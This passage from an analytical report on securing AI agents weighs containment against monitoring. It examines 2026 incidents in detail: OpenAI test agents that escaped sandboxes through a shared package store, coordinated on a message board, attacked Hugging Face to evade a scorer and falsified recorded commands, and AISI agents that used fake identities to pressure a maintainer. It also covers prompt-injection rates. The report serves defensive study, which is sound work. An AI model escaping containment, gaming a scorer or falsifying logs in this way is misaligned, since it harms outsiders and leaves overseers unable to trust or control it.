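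The guidance also recommends collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning the rules that detect anomalies, starting with the riskiest agents. Rules based on human behaviour transfer poorly to agents, because a coding agent that starts many programs at once may look like an attack. The riskiest agents therefore run for a month before the rules fit them, and until then a company has to rely on controls that need no baseline, such as refusing every tool call that no rule allows. AWS's *Agentic security* recommends baselines that adapt as agents change, but an attacker who moves slowly could then shift the baseline, as Axelsson warned.

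When an alarm is serious, the guidance calls for action on four layers at once:

- Revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its sessions.
- Block outgoing network traffic.
- Disable its tools and freeze its state for investigators.
- Restrict access to data and record more detail.

Any single restriction leaves gaps. An agent without credentials can still delete local files, and an agent without internet access can still damage internal services. Revoking a credential may not keep an agent out either. In July 2026, some of OpenAI's agents recovered a signing key and used it to create a new administrator credential. Cancelling only that credential would not have kept them out, because they could have used the key to create another.

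The circuit breakers in the guidance act without human confirmation, because an agent won't stop to reconsider after a warning as a person might. AWS reserves automatic containment for some behaviours and leaves others to human judgement. Ghifiardi connected a decoy login service to the records service and showed how fast a narrow response can be. The system refused the attacker's otherwise valid key within 303 milliseconds of the start of the attacker's decoy login, while a legitimate client completed all 100 of its requests. This was a single laboratory run, so it does not show how the method would perform under heavy traffic.

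If many agents share a flaw, staff may need to stop all of them. OpenAI is developing tools that halt evaluations selected by workload type, agent type or task. Such a stop also interrupts agents that have done nothing wrong, which is more acceptable in tests than in a service customers depend on.

### Late, shared and ordinary-looking effects

The effects of an agent's actions become visible only after it has acted, so monitoring them cannot undo a file leak. A monitor that reads the agent's reasoning may detect the plan earlier.

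When many agents work at once, it is hard to tell which one took an action. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same credential for its package proxy, so the credential alone could not identify the agent behind a request. Separate credentials help, and SANS Institute's *AI Beyond Prompts* (2026) cites a survey in which 74% of organisations already ran agents that needed their own credentials. But agents can pass keys and data to one another, as OpenAI's did, so the account that sends a file out may not belong to the agent that took it. Blocking a network address instead of an account can cut off uninvolved clients that share the address.

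A harmful transfer can also look routine. According to Vectra AI's *AWS Compromised by AI Agents in Minutes*, the attacker in the eight-minute case used only valid credentials and standard AWS services. Claude broke into three organisations during Anthropic's tests, and the two that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed. Volume alarms miss a stolen password because it is only a few bytes long, and content scanners cannot read an encrypted archive. If the coding agent uploads a file to a permitted site, the network log may look the same whether the developer asked for a release or a stranger used a bug report to ask for the customer table. To tell these cases apart, an investigator needs to know which file the agent sent and why, and the best evidence of the reason is usually in the transcript.

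## The agent breaches of 2026 as evidence

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 even though they were working in sandboxes without direct internet access and OpenAI's security tools had already raised alarms about them. OpenAI has published a detailed account of how both containment and monitoring failed.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such work, to measure the models' full ability. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents could install software libraries by contacting Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI ran inside its research network so that agents would not need the public registries. Many workloads logged in to Artifactory with the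 same credential.

### From a shared note to an intrusion

Agents had been misusing the store for weeks, at first during training. On 8 May, one agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on web links it could not open. It tried to reach the internet through Artifactory and failed. Four days later, another agent that was missing a file left a note in the store asking other agents to upload it. Agents in other runs found such notes and added their own, until the store served as a message board. The shared credential already let them leave files there, so they did not need to exploit a flaw.

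| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the store | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator rights over the store | An alert about a port sweep (a search for services that accept connections) led responders to the test, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop |
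| 4–6 July | Used the store so heavily that it went down | Responders discovered the takeover, rebuilt the store, withdrew the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the known flaws |
| 7–8 July | Reached the internet again and started a new message board | Tests resumed on 7 July |
| 10 July | Found Hugging Face users' credentials online and shared them | No reported alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | No reported alert |
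| 19–20 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research systems | An alert about unusual identity-related requests led staff to stop the test, and a day later they connected their agents to the intrusion |

Hugging Face itself ended the attack by cutting off the agents' access on 13 July. It disclosed the intrusion three days later, before OpenAI knew that its agents were responsible.

By then the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from one server to administrator-level access in several computing clusters in under 13 hours. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face found they had opened no customer content except five datasets apparently connected to the tests. The actual harm was much smaller than the blast radius, mainly because the agents were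 looking for material about their test, and no control would have limited them to that material.

The July repairs failed less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, when agents reached the internet through it. OpenAI had closed the routes it knew about, but the agents found another flaw in the same software. They also recreated the message board by writing messages in folder names, which required only the access they needed to install packages. After 20 July, OpenAI removed the store from the agents' environment and at first blocked all outgoing connections. Removing the store closes that route even if the software still has flaws, but OpenAI then has to supply packages some other way.

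### The outside investigation

OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies how to control them, to examine the agents' messages and transcripts over six days at its offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had already spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began, over 90% joined it. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task.

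OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions online, but Wijk and colleagues think they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and reject an answer obtained in a forbidden way. OpenAI had never implemented the check they were trying to evade, so nobody could have predicted this target by asking what an agent needed to finish the test.

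The investigators also found that some agents had falsified their records. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, the recorded command was not the one that had run. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that no tampering it observed changed the logs its monitors read, unless those logs differ from the transcripts it gave the investigators. The falsified commands were small experiments, and the agents showed no sign of trying to alter their written reasoning. A chain-of-thought monitor could therefore still have detected the plan, but one that relied on the recorded commands might have missed what the agent did.

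OpenAI set the period under investigation, from 26 June to 13 July, and could redact unpublished information, although Wijk and colleagues write that they disclosed any important redactions. Their data covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They had to delegate much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and it made errors that they did not notice for some time. Their remit excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the break-in and the planned repairs. Their work is good evidence of what the agents did, but it does not independently confirm OpenAI's statements about safeguards.

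### Four separate failures

OpenAI's limit on direct internet access worked. On 9 July, an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox tried to connect to the internet, and the network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory, the package store, which had its own outside connection. A list of the agent's permissions would not have revealed this indirect route, because it would have shown only that the agent could install packages and could not use the internet. If OpenAI had copied the necessary packages into Artifactory in advance and given it no outside connection, the agents could still have taken over Artifactory, but they could not have used it to reach Hugging Face.

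The second failure was shared state. OpenAI had put the agents in separate containers but let them all use Artifactory, where each could see traces of the others' work. Wijk and colleagues explain that Artifactory was not designed to keep its users isolated. When one agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials, it posted them on a board that all the agents could read. What agents had learned also stayed on the board after their runs ended, and some agents risked failing their own task to gain information for the rest.

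A simple model shows how much sharing matters. Suppose that each of n agents has a probability p of finding a way out on its own. The expected number of agents that can get out is

Isolated: n · p

Sharing discoveries: n · (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

If each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out of the sandbox (an invented figure), isolated agents produce about 1.2 escapes on average. If every agent can read and use every discovery, the average is about 840. The chance that at least one agent gets out is roughly 70% in both cases. Separating the agents would therefore have greatly reduced the number that could exploit each flaw, but it would not have made the sandbox secure.

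Monitoring was also incomplete. The agents discussed their cheating openly, but OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring had focused on its internal coding agents and did not cover tests such as this one. OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its researchers considered important, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). From the evening of 8 July to the end of 13 July, the agents posted an average of more than 500 messages and files an hour, yet OpenAI's account records no alert in that time. The alert on 19 July concerned an attack on OpenAI's own systems. Without that attack, the company might have taken longer to identify its agents as the intruders.

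The fourth failure was that people received alarms and let the test continue. On 27 June, responders correctly traced the port sweep to the test and saw that agents were using Artifactory both as a message board and as a way to reach other systems. A better detector would have added little to what they knew. The agents had left the area where OpenAI had permitted hacking, but the responders might have misjudged the danger because a hacking test produces activity that looks like hacking. OpenAI writes that even on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise that the board existed or why it mattered, so evidently the responders' findings from June had not reached them. The company is now defining which behaviours staff must escalate and who can stop a run.

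### What OpenAI says would have worked

OpenAI claims that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote explicitly about cheating and had reached the internet by 8 July, three days before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI gives no test method, detection rate or number of false alarms. It also revised the monitoring after the incident, when its staff knew what the agents had done. The company acknowledges that hindsight improved its reviews of old runs, and hindsight very probably helped here too. The monitoring could do worse on a kind of misconduct that nobody has seen yet.

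Paging staff earlier would have helped only if somebody had acted on the page. The port-sweep alert came two weeks before the breach, much more warning than the new monitor would supposedly have given. The claim therefore depends just as much on staff following OpenAI's new 30-minute rule for pausing suspicious activity.

A later incident raises doubts about how quickly OpenAI can stop a run. California alleges that on 20 September an agent escaped its sandbox during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to IBTimes UK's report of the allegation, OpenAI detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested this account. If it is right, OpenAI had improved its detection more than its ability to stop an agent. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July,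 or around 150 an hour. At that rate, agents could take about 300 actions in two hours, and considerably more at the height of an attack.

OpenAI makes several other claims about the safeguards it uses in its products:

| Safeguard | OpenAI's finding | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-review, in which another model checks actions that need extra permissions | In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most dangerous actions in each run tested | The number of runs, how OpenAI chose them, and how many harmless actions it would also have flagged |
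| Codex's harness and system prompt | In preliminary experiments, the tendency to compromise outside infrastructure could fall below 1% of its original level | Whether the effect would last through long runs with messages from other agents |
| Classifiers that block dangerous hacking tasks | They would have flagged the high-risk test responses as unsafe | Whether they could distinguish the assigned hacking from the attack on Hugging Face |

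The auto-review result comes from recorded runs, in which the agent cannot respond to being blocked. In a live run, a block might stop the attack early, because later steps depended on earlier ones. It might instead lead a persistent agent to look for another route, as the network controls did on 9 July. The experiment can't show which would happen more often.

Changing the prompt had a large effect for so little effort. But if the tendency to join the attack had fallen to 1%, about seven of the 700 participants would still have joined, and on a shared board one successful agent can help all the others. The classifier result is of little use for deciding how to protect this kind of test, because a classifier that treats the assigned work as dangerous prevents the test from measuring what a model can do. OpenAI had turned it off for that reason. Wijk and colleagues think the classifiers would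 probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, but they did not investigate this.

### Tests with an open internet connection

In Anthropic's three break-ins, a misunderstanding had left the internet connection open, so the intended boundary did not exist. These cases are therefore not evidence of how well a sandbox withstands a capable agent. A simple test of the boundary would have revealed the mistake. NPR reports that Meta has also found its AI systems hacking into places where they should not have been.

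The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had left the connection open on purpose, to measure what its test agents could do with the resources of a human attacker. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs in July 2026 in which seven models tried to solve hacking challenges on simulated networks. AISI had also disabled the developers' classifiers. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations:

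| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, then used several fake identities to press one of them to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on a vigilant person.

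No agent tried to break out of AISI's sandbox. The sandbox protected the institute's other systems as intended, but it allowed open internet access, so it did nothing to protect outsiders. AISI writes that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider it quickly enough as models became more capable.

AISI's monitoring caught the misconduct late, and partly by luck. The misconduct began on 25 July, and security staff noticed it on 28 July because an agent had sent data through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. An agent using ordinary connections might not have triggered the alarm. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alarm, although it had far fewer runs to examine than OpenAI did. It is now building finer network controls and monitors that can block an action during a test.

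The AISI runs also shared state. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found the messages and reused the accounts and files it had left behind. Separate containers cannot prevent this if all the agents can write to the same public website. Because the runs shared state, the nine Mythos 5 runs were not independent, and the table cannot give a reliable estimate of how often that model would misbehave elsewhere.

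### Poor sandboxes or misaligned models

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but ran them with too little supervision in a "flawed and exploitable testing environment", and should therefore have foreseen the attack. The state argues that talk of rogue AI distracts from this simpler cause. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that this does not mean 80 successful attacks, and the allegations remain unproven. OpenAI told NPR that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

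The timeline supports much of the state's argument. OpenAI's agents used previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, so the company could not have blocked each one in advance. But it could have foreseen the general route after 26 May, when agents first used the store to reach the internet and some OpenAI staff saw disallowed access. One part of the complaint is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's account. The state says OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but according to OpenAI's technical report, the company's own alert on 19 July led staff to stop the test, and evidence from both companies then revealed the connection.

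A poor sandbox does not explain why the agents tried to leave it. OpenAI describes their behaviour as misaligned and attributes it to an unusual combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to come up as a solved one. Agents that spent longer reasoning were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI had sometimes rewarded the model during training for getting round its limits, so the habit predated this test.

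The scoring may also have encouraged cheating. Brad Knox, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, examined it with two co-authors. Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face* reports their reading that an agent that could not solve a task received the same failing mark whether it admitted this or got caught cheating. For such an agent, cheating had a higher expected score than honesty if there was any chance of getting away with it. This doesn't prove that the incentive caused the agents' behavior, and Knox calls it only a probable part of the cause.

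AISI's results are evidence that the model matters too. All seven models had an open connection, but most of the misconduct came from one. Task difficulty doesn't explain all of the misconduct, because some agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed for a legitimate solution. In other runs, an error led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. AISI is still unsure when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

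The best explanation of the Hugging Face intrusion is a failure of both the sandbox and the model. The agents had to be willing to attack an outsider and have a route to one, so removing either would have prevented the attack. An operator can check for a route by listing what each shared service can contact and trying to get out through it. Willingness is much harder to check directly, because it varied with the difficulty of the task, the length of the run, the instructions and what other agents had written. OpenAI's staff had evidence of both problems by the end of June, and stopping the test then would have prevented the intrusion without further diagnosis.

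## The argument for using both

The argument for combining monitoring with containment has five premises:

1. Monitors miss some harmful actions.
2. Some harm happens faster than anyone can respond.
3. Limits can hold whatever the agent intends.
4. Useful work requires some dangerous access.
5. Limits have flaws.

If monitors miss things and some harm is too fast to interrupt, an operator who only monitors will sooner or later suffer a loss that a limit could have prevented. If useful work requires dangerous access and limits have flaws, relying on limits alone will lead to losses that a monitor might have caught. How much effort each control deserves depends on the agent's access and on whether the two controls tend to fail together.

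### Misses and repeated attempts

The evidence for the first premise is strong. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of overeager actions in its original test, and human testers did far worse in the later experiment. A model's own resistance to attack is also an imperfect filter.

Even a very low failure rate matters if there are many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability h, independently of the others, the probability that at least one of T attempts succeeds is

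P = 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ

If each of T independent attempts succeeds with probability h, the probability P that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − h)ᵀ. At h = 0.1%, P is 1.0% after 10 attempts, 9.5% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. While P is small, it is close to h · T, so it grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts.

Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, apply the same formula to an agent that works through T steps without review. If T steps give a probability of P, then 2T steps give P(2 − P), which is always less than twice P. They incorrectly write that doubling T more than doubles the probability when h is small. Risk can grow faster than the length of a run if h rises during the run. In the July test, OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up on a task and often turned to more forbidden methods as they kept working, a pattern that a formula with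 a fixed h does not describe.

Anthropic's attack success rates for Claude Opus 4.7 are roughly 0.1% for one attempt and 5 to 6% after 100. The second figure is lower than the 9.5% that 100 independent attempts at 0.1% would give, although the attacker adapted between attempts, which should have raised it. Rounding could explain the whole gap, since a true rate of 0.055% would give 5.4%. Differences between scenarios also lower the figure. If an attack has a 1% chance per attempt in one scenario out of ten and no chance in the other nine, the average is still 0.1% for one attempt but only 6.3% after 100, because repeated attempts don't help in those nine.

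Results for other Claude models also fall below the independent estimate. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 from Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026):

| Model | Success in one attempt | Number of attempts | Reported success | If attempts were independent |
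|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 100 | 5–6% | 9.5% |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

Rounding cannot explain the gap for Opus 4.5, so its attempts were not independent. The last two rows come from a newer benchmark, so the Opus 5 and Opus 4.7 figures are not comparable. According to TechFeed, the newer benchmark replaced the older one because Claude models had almost reached the best possible score on the older one.

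For these models, the independent formula gives a cautious estimate if h is right for the attacker. An attacker who knows a company's systems well might start with a much higher h. Buyers also need results for repeated attempts, which not every developer publishes. When VentureBeat compared the safety documents for Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it found that Anthropic reported results for up to 200 attempts, while OpenAI reported a single score.

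### Better models

Recent results do not show that models will soon resist attacks well enough to make limits unnecessary. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. If each scenario counts as one independent trial, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 2.3%. Other models are much weaker. On the benchmark that Schneier on Security describes, attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, ten times the rate for Opus 5.

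Failure rates also depend on how an attack reaches the agent. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks through chat but on 3.77% of attacks hidden in material the agent was processing, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026). None of these tests covers an agent that oversteps when no one is attacking it, as the PocketOS agent did.

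Better models also tend to receive more access. Anthropic writes that safeguards and training have steadily reduced the likelihood of failure, while the potential damage keeps growing. If a new model fails half as often but its operator gives it access to systems worth three times as much, the expected loss rises by half. In April 2026, Anthropic decided that the blast radius of Claude Mythos Preview was too large for release. It expects to release similarly capable models more widely as safeguards improve and others secure their critical systems.

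### Harm that outpaces the response

The PocketOS deletion was over too quickly for anyone to respond to an alert. A gate that holds each action for review avoids this problem, so the second premise applies only to monitors that check actions as they happen or afterwards.

Nagaraj and Lee go further, proving within their model that no amount of detection or repair can make the risk of extreme irreversible harm acceptable. Only prevention can, which they define as making the harmful action impossible, for example by removing the tool that performs it. The proof assumes that review cannot intercept the irreversible action. That holds for a log someone reads the next morning but not for a gate that checks actions before they run, so the theorem does not show that all monitoring is useless against irreversible harm. However, if a gate lets such an action through, no later control can undo the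 harm.

### Limits and capable agents

Anthropic's phishing exercise supports the third premise, because a block on outgoing traffic would have stopped the transfer even though the user had apparently asked for it. During the July intrusion, OpenAI's network controls also blocked a direct connection from an agent that had taken control of the virtual machine around its sandbox.

Those controls worked because they were outside the machine that the agent had taken over. Anthropic lists six main isolation mechanisms for Claude Cowork's virtual machine. Only two of them operate outside its kernel, and those two would keep working even if an agent took full control of the virtual machine. The other four might not, and Anthropic deliberately relies on them less.

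Capability helps an agent only against limits that it can attack. An agent cannot leak a key that it never receives, either directly or through another service, and it cannot delete a backup on a disconnected disk. A sceptic may still object that a sufficiently capable agent will escape from any sandbox, so limits only create false confidence. The July agents did find previously unknown flaws, and more capable ones will presumably find more. That is a good reason to remove dangerous resources from an agent's surroundings where possible, instead of only restricting access to them. It does not justify relying on monitoring alone, since a capable agent may also learn to deceive its monitor.

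### Access that the work requires

Removing resources can block useful work, and in tests both Portico and Noyan's classifier interfered with some legitimate tasks. An operator should therefore compare the expected loss a limit prevents with the value of the work it blocks. For a company that saves $300,000 a year by letting an agent maintain its production database, a limit that ends this work is worthwhile only if it prevents more than $300,000 a year in expected losses.

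Some limits make an agent more useful. Anthropic offers a ready-made container for Claude Code so that the agent can work unattended, without asking for approval at each step. Some work doesn't need an agent. The six cyber agencies led by the Australian Signals Directorate advise organisations to consider lower-risk alternatives for repetitive tasks. A fixed script that resets the test database every night needs permission to delete records, but nobody can make it delete something else by giving it new instructions.

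For the remaining work, the agent needs some access that it can misuse, and the resulting harms may be too small for any limit to prevent. In a note on an August 2026 report by ABC News, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes an AI assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without its user's explicit approval, and it could not undo the removal. Losing one place is a minor harm, but thousands of assistants doing the same would make the booking system unfair to everyone else.

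Suppose a customer-service agent is allowed to give refunds of up to $20, and wrongly refunds $15 in 2% of 100,000 conversations. The company loses $30,000 even though every refund is within the limit. A cumulative budget would cap the total, but it would eventually block deserved refunds too.

Monitoring suits this kind of harm because a reviewer does not have to catch every case. Each repetition gives the reviewer another chance to find the problem, just as repeated attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed once. If 2% of conversations contain a wrongful refund, a random sample of 200 has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰) of including at least one. A reviewer who recognises it can then have the agent corrected.

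### What a damage cap is worth

The Cowork file theft and the July intrusion are strong evidence for the fifth premise, that limits have flaws. Limits can also stop working after a sound review. Anthropic notes that a tool hosted by another company can change its behaviour at any time after a customer approves it.

A simple model shows how much an imperfect limit adds to an imperfect monitor. Suppose an agent makes ten harmful attempts in a year, a monitor misses 17% of them, and each uncaught failure costs $1 million. The expected loss is 10 × 0.17 × $1,000,000 = $1.7 million. The company can improve the monitor so that it misses half as many, or cap the damage from each failure at $20,000, for example with a spending limit. With both controls, the general formula is

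L = n · [(1 − q) · m · C + q · m_f · D]

Here n is the number of harmful attempts, q is the probability that the cap fails, C is the damage when the cap holds, and D is the damage when it fails. The monitor's miss rate is m while the cap holds and m_f when the cap has failed. The results are

| Controls | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Monitor that misses 17% | $1,700,000 |
| Monitor that misses 8.5% | $850,000 |
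| Cap that fails 1% of the time, without a monitor | $298,000 |
| Monitor that misses 17%, with a cap that never fails | $34,000 |
| The same monitor, with a cap that fails 1% of the time independently | About $51,000 |
| The same monitor and cap, but the monitor always fails when the cap does | About $134,000 |

The cap saves more than the better monitor because it removes 98% of the damage, while halving the misses removes only half. But if the best available cap still allowed $600,000 of damage per failure, the loss would be $1.02 million, and improving the monitor would be the better choice. Caps are often this ineffective against password leaks, since limits on the volume of outgoing data barely affect them.

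Adding the monitor to a cap that fails 1% of the time cuts the expected loss from $298,000 to $51,000, so the monitor is still valuable. But the dollar amounts are invented, and the 17% comes from a small test without a deliberate attacker, so a company should use its own figures.

The model also addresses the worry that tight limits make people careless. Anthropic says that a tight perimeter allows an operator to relax oversight. In the worst case, a company that adds the cap stops monitoring altogether, and its expected loss is $298,000, still far below the $1.7 million with monitoring alone. Replacing the monitor with the cap would leave the company worse off only if the cap failed more than about 15% of the time.

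A limit can fail repeatedly if nobody checks it, as when GitLab jobs keep running without their sandbox. An operator should therefore relax oversight because of a limit only while a test confirms that the limit is working.

### Controls that fail together

The last two rows of the table describe the same monitor and cap, and differ only in whether the monitor and cap fail together. An attempt has to get past both to cause the full $1 million loss. The chance of at least one such loss in ten attempts is 1.7% if they fail independently, and 9.6% if the monitor fails whenever the cap does.

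Improving the monitor's ordinary performance helps only a little in the second case. Halving the share of attempts it misses when the cap holds reduces the expected loss from $134,000 to $117,000. Making the cap fail half as often reduces it to $84,000. Separating the two controls, so that the monitor still catches 83% of attempts when the cap fails, reduces the expected loss to $51,000 without improving either control.

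A cap may also fail for all ten attempts at once, for example because someone misconfigured it at the start of the year. The expected loss stays the same, but the company has a 1% chance of losing $10 million if the monitor fails too. That might bankrupt a company that could survive a single $1 million loss.

Controls fail together when they share a weakness. If the monitor runs on the same machine as the sandbox's proxy, an agent that takes over the machine can disable both. Someone with a single administrator's key may be able to change the network rules and switch off the alarms. A monitor built on the same model as the agent may be misled by the same text. Nagaraj and Lee similarly argue that when a large group of agents runs on one foundation model, a single fault can affect all of them, and adding more agents does not reduce the risk.

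The circumstances that cause harmful actions can also weaken the controls. Nagaraj and Lee call this "wrong-way risk", a term from banking. An attack can make an agent act harmfully while also suppressing detection and widening the agent's access. In their simulation, attackers triggered only 3% of episodes but 98% of the worst 1%, and the expected loss was 2.1 times the product of the average likelihood, severity and reach. They chose the inputs for illustration, so the simulation shows why the factors cannot be averaged separately, but not how large the error is in practice.

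The July test at OpenAI was similar. The agents were practising the skills they needed to break out, the classifiers were off, and the alarms may have looked normal for a hacking test. An estimate of monitoring performance based on ordinary coding sessions would have been far too optimistic.

OpenAI now recommends several overlapping, independent controls for each security goal, and argues that agents would have to get past all of them at the same time. This is true only if staff repair broken controls promptly. OpenAI's own agents found their routes one at a time, over several weeks. Suppose two independent limits each have a 10% chance of failing in any month. If staff find and repair every failure by the end of the month, the chance that both fail in the same month at least once in a year is about 11%. If nobody notices the failures, the chance that both are down by the end of the year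 is about 51%. Adding a second limit is therefore more worthwhile when staff also monitor the limits for failures.

### Anthropic, OpenAI and the six agencies

Anthropic's engineers advise restricting an agent's environment before trying to steer the model's behaviour. They cite the phishing exercise and the Cowork file theft as two of their most instructive incidents. In both, data left by a permitted route, so the examples support containment. Other incidents at Anthropic support monitoring, such as the one in which auto mode blocked an attempt to grant full administrative control. Anthropic describes auto mode as one layer inside a sandbox, and as the defence that has to compensate when limits on the environment are unavailable.

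OpenAI is expanding both approaches after the July intrusion, without ranking them. It now bars high-risk research workloads from any direct or indirect internet access, except through a service that supplies stored copies of web material for particular tasks. Two layers of network isolation enforce this, one at the sandbox and one in the computing cluster around it. OpenAI designed the new system assuming that an agent may take over a whole machine or service. It is also adding sensors on individual machines, decoys and much wider chain-of-thought monitoring. Limits matter more for research workloads because these often run without the safeguards in OpenAI's products. OpenAI has published these changes as a plan and has not yet provided measurements of how well they work together.

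The six agencies would first limit the potential harm by introducing agents on low-risk tasks, expanding access in stages and withdrawing it after failures. They also want human approval for actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. The system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. Until standards mature, the agencies advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

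For decisions with moderate stakes, the agencies suggest approval by several agents, but copies of the same model may all make the same mistake and approve a bad decision. The guidance lists dozens of practices without figures for what each one achieves, so a company with a limited budget has to set its own priorities.

### Dividing the effort

A company can set those priorities by asking three questions about each kind of action its agent can take. Can staff undo the harm in time? If not, can they respond before the harm is complete? Can the reviewer recognise a harmful action from the information available?

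| Can staff undo the harm? | Can they respond before it is complete? | Can the reviewer recognise it? | Where most of the effort should go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Either | Recovery, with review after the action |
| No | Yes | Yes | Live monitoring and a tested way to stop the agent |
| No | Yes | No | Automatic caps on rate, duration and total |
| No | No | Yes | Approval before each action, with a damage cap behind it |
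| No | No | No | Removing the access |

The answer to the first question is yes only if staff would notice the harm and repair it in time, using backups that the agent cannot reach. Harm to outsiders also counts, even if the company's own systems recover.

The third question depends on both the reviewer's expertise and the information the reviewer receives. Anthropic matches the strength of isolation to the user's ability to judge the agent's actions, and warns against too much friction for experts and too much trust in other users. Even an expert can misjudge a request that leaves out something important or arrives after dozens of others. A company that uses a model as the reviewer should test it on the kind of action it will review, including attempts to mislead it.

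At the coding company, the developer can reverse a bad edit to the repository, so the agent can edit freely as long as someone reviews the code before it is installed in production. An agent that rents cloud servers runs up its bill over hours, so there is time to send an alert and shut the agent down, and a spending cap limits the bill if nobody responds. Publishing a release is immediate and hard to take back, but the developer can inspect the files first, so the agent should wait for approval.

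Emptying the customer table also takes effect immediately, and the command does not show which database the password opens. The agent should therefore have a password only for the test database. If production records need deleting, the agent can prepare the command, and a database administrator can check it against a recent backup before running it.
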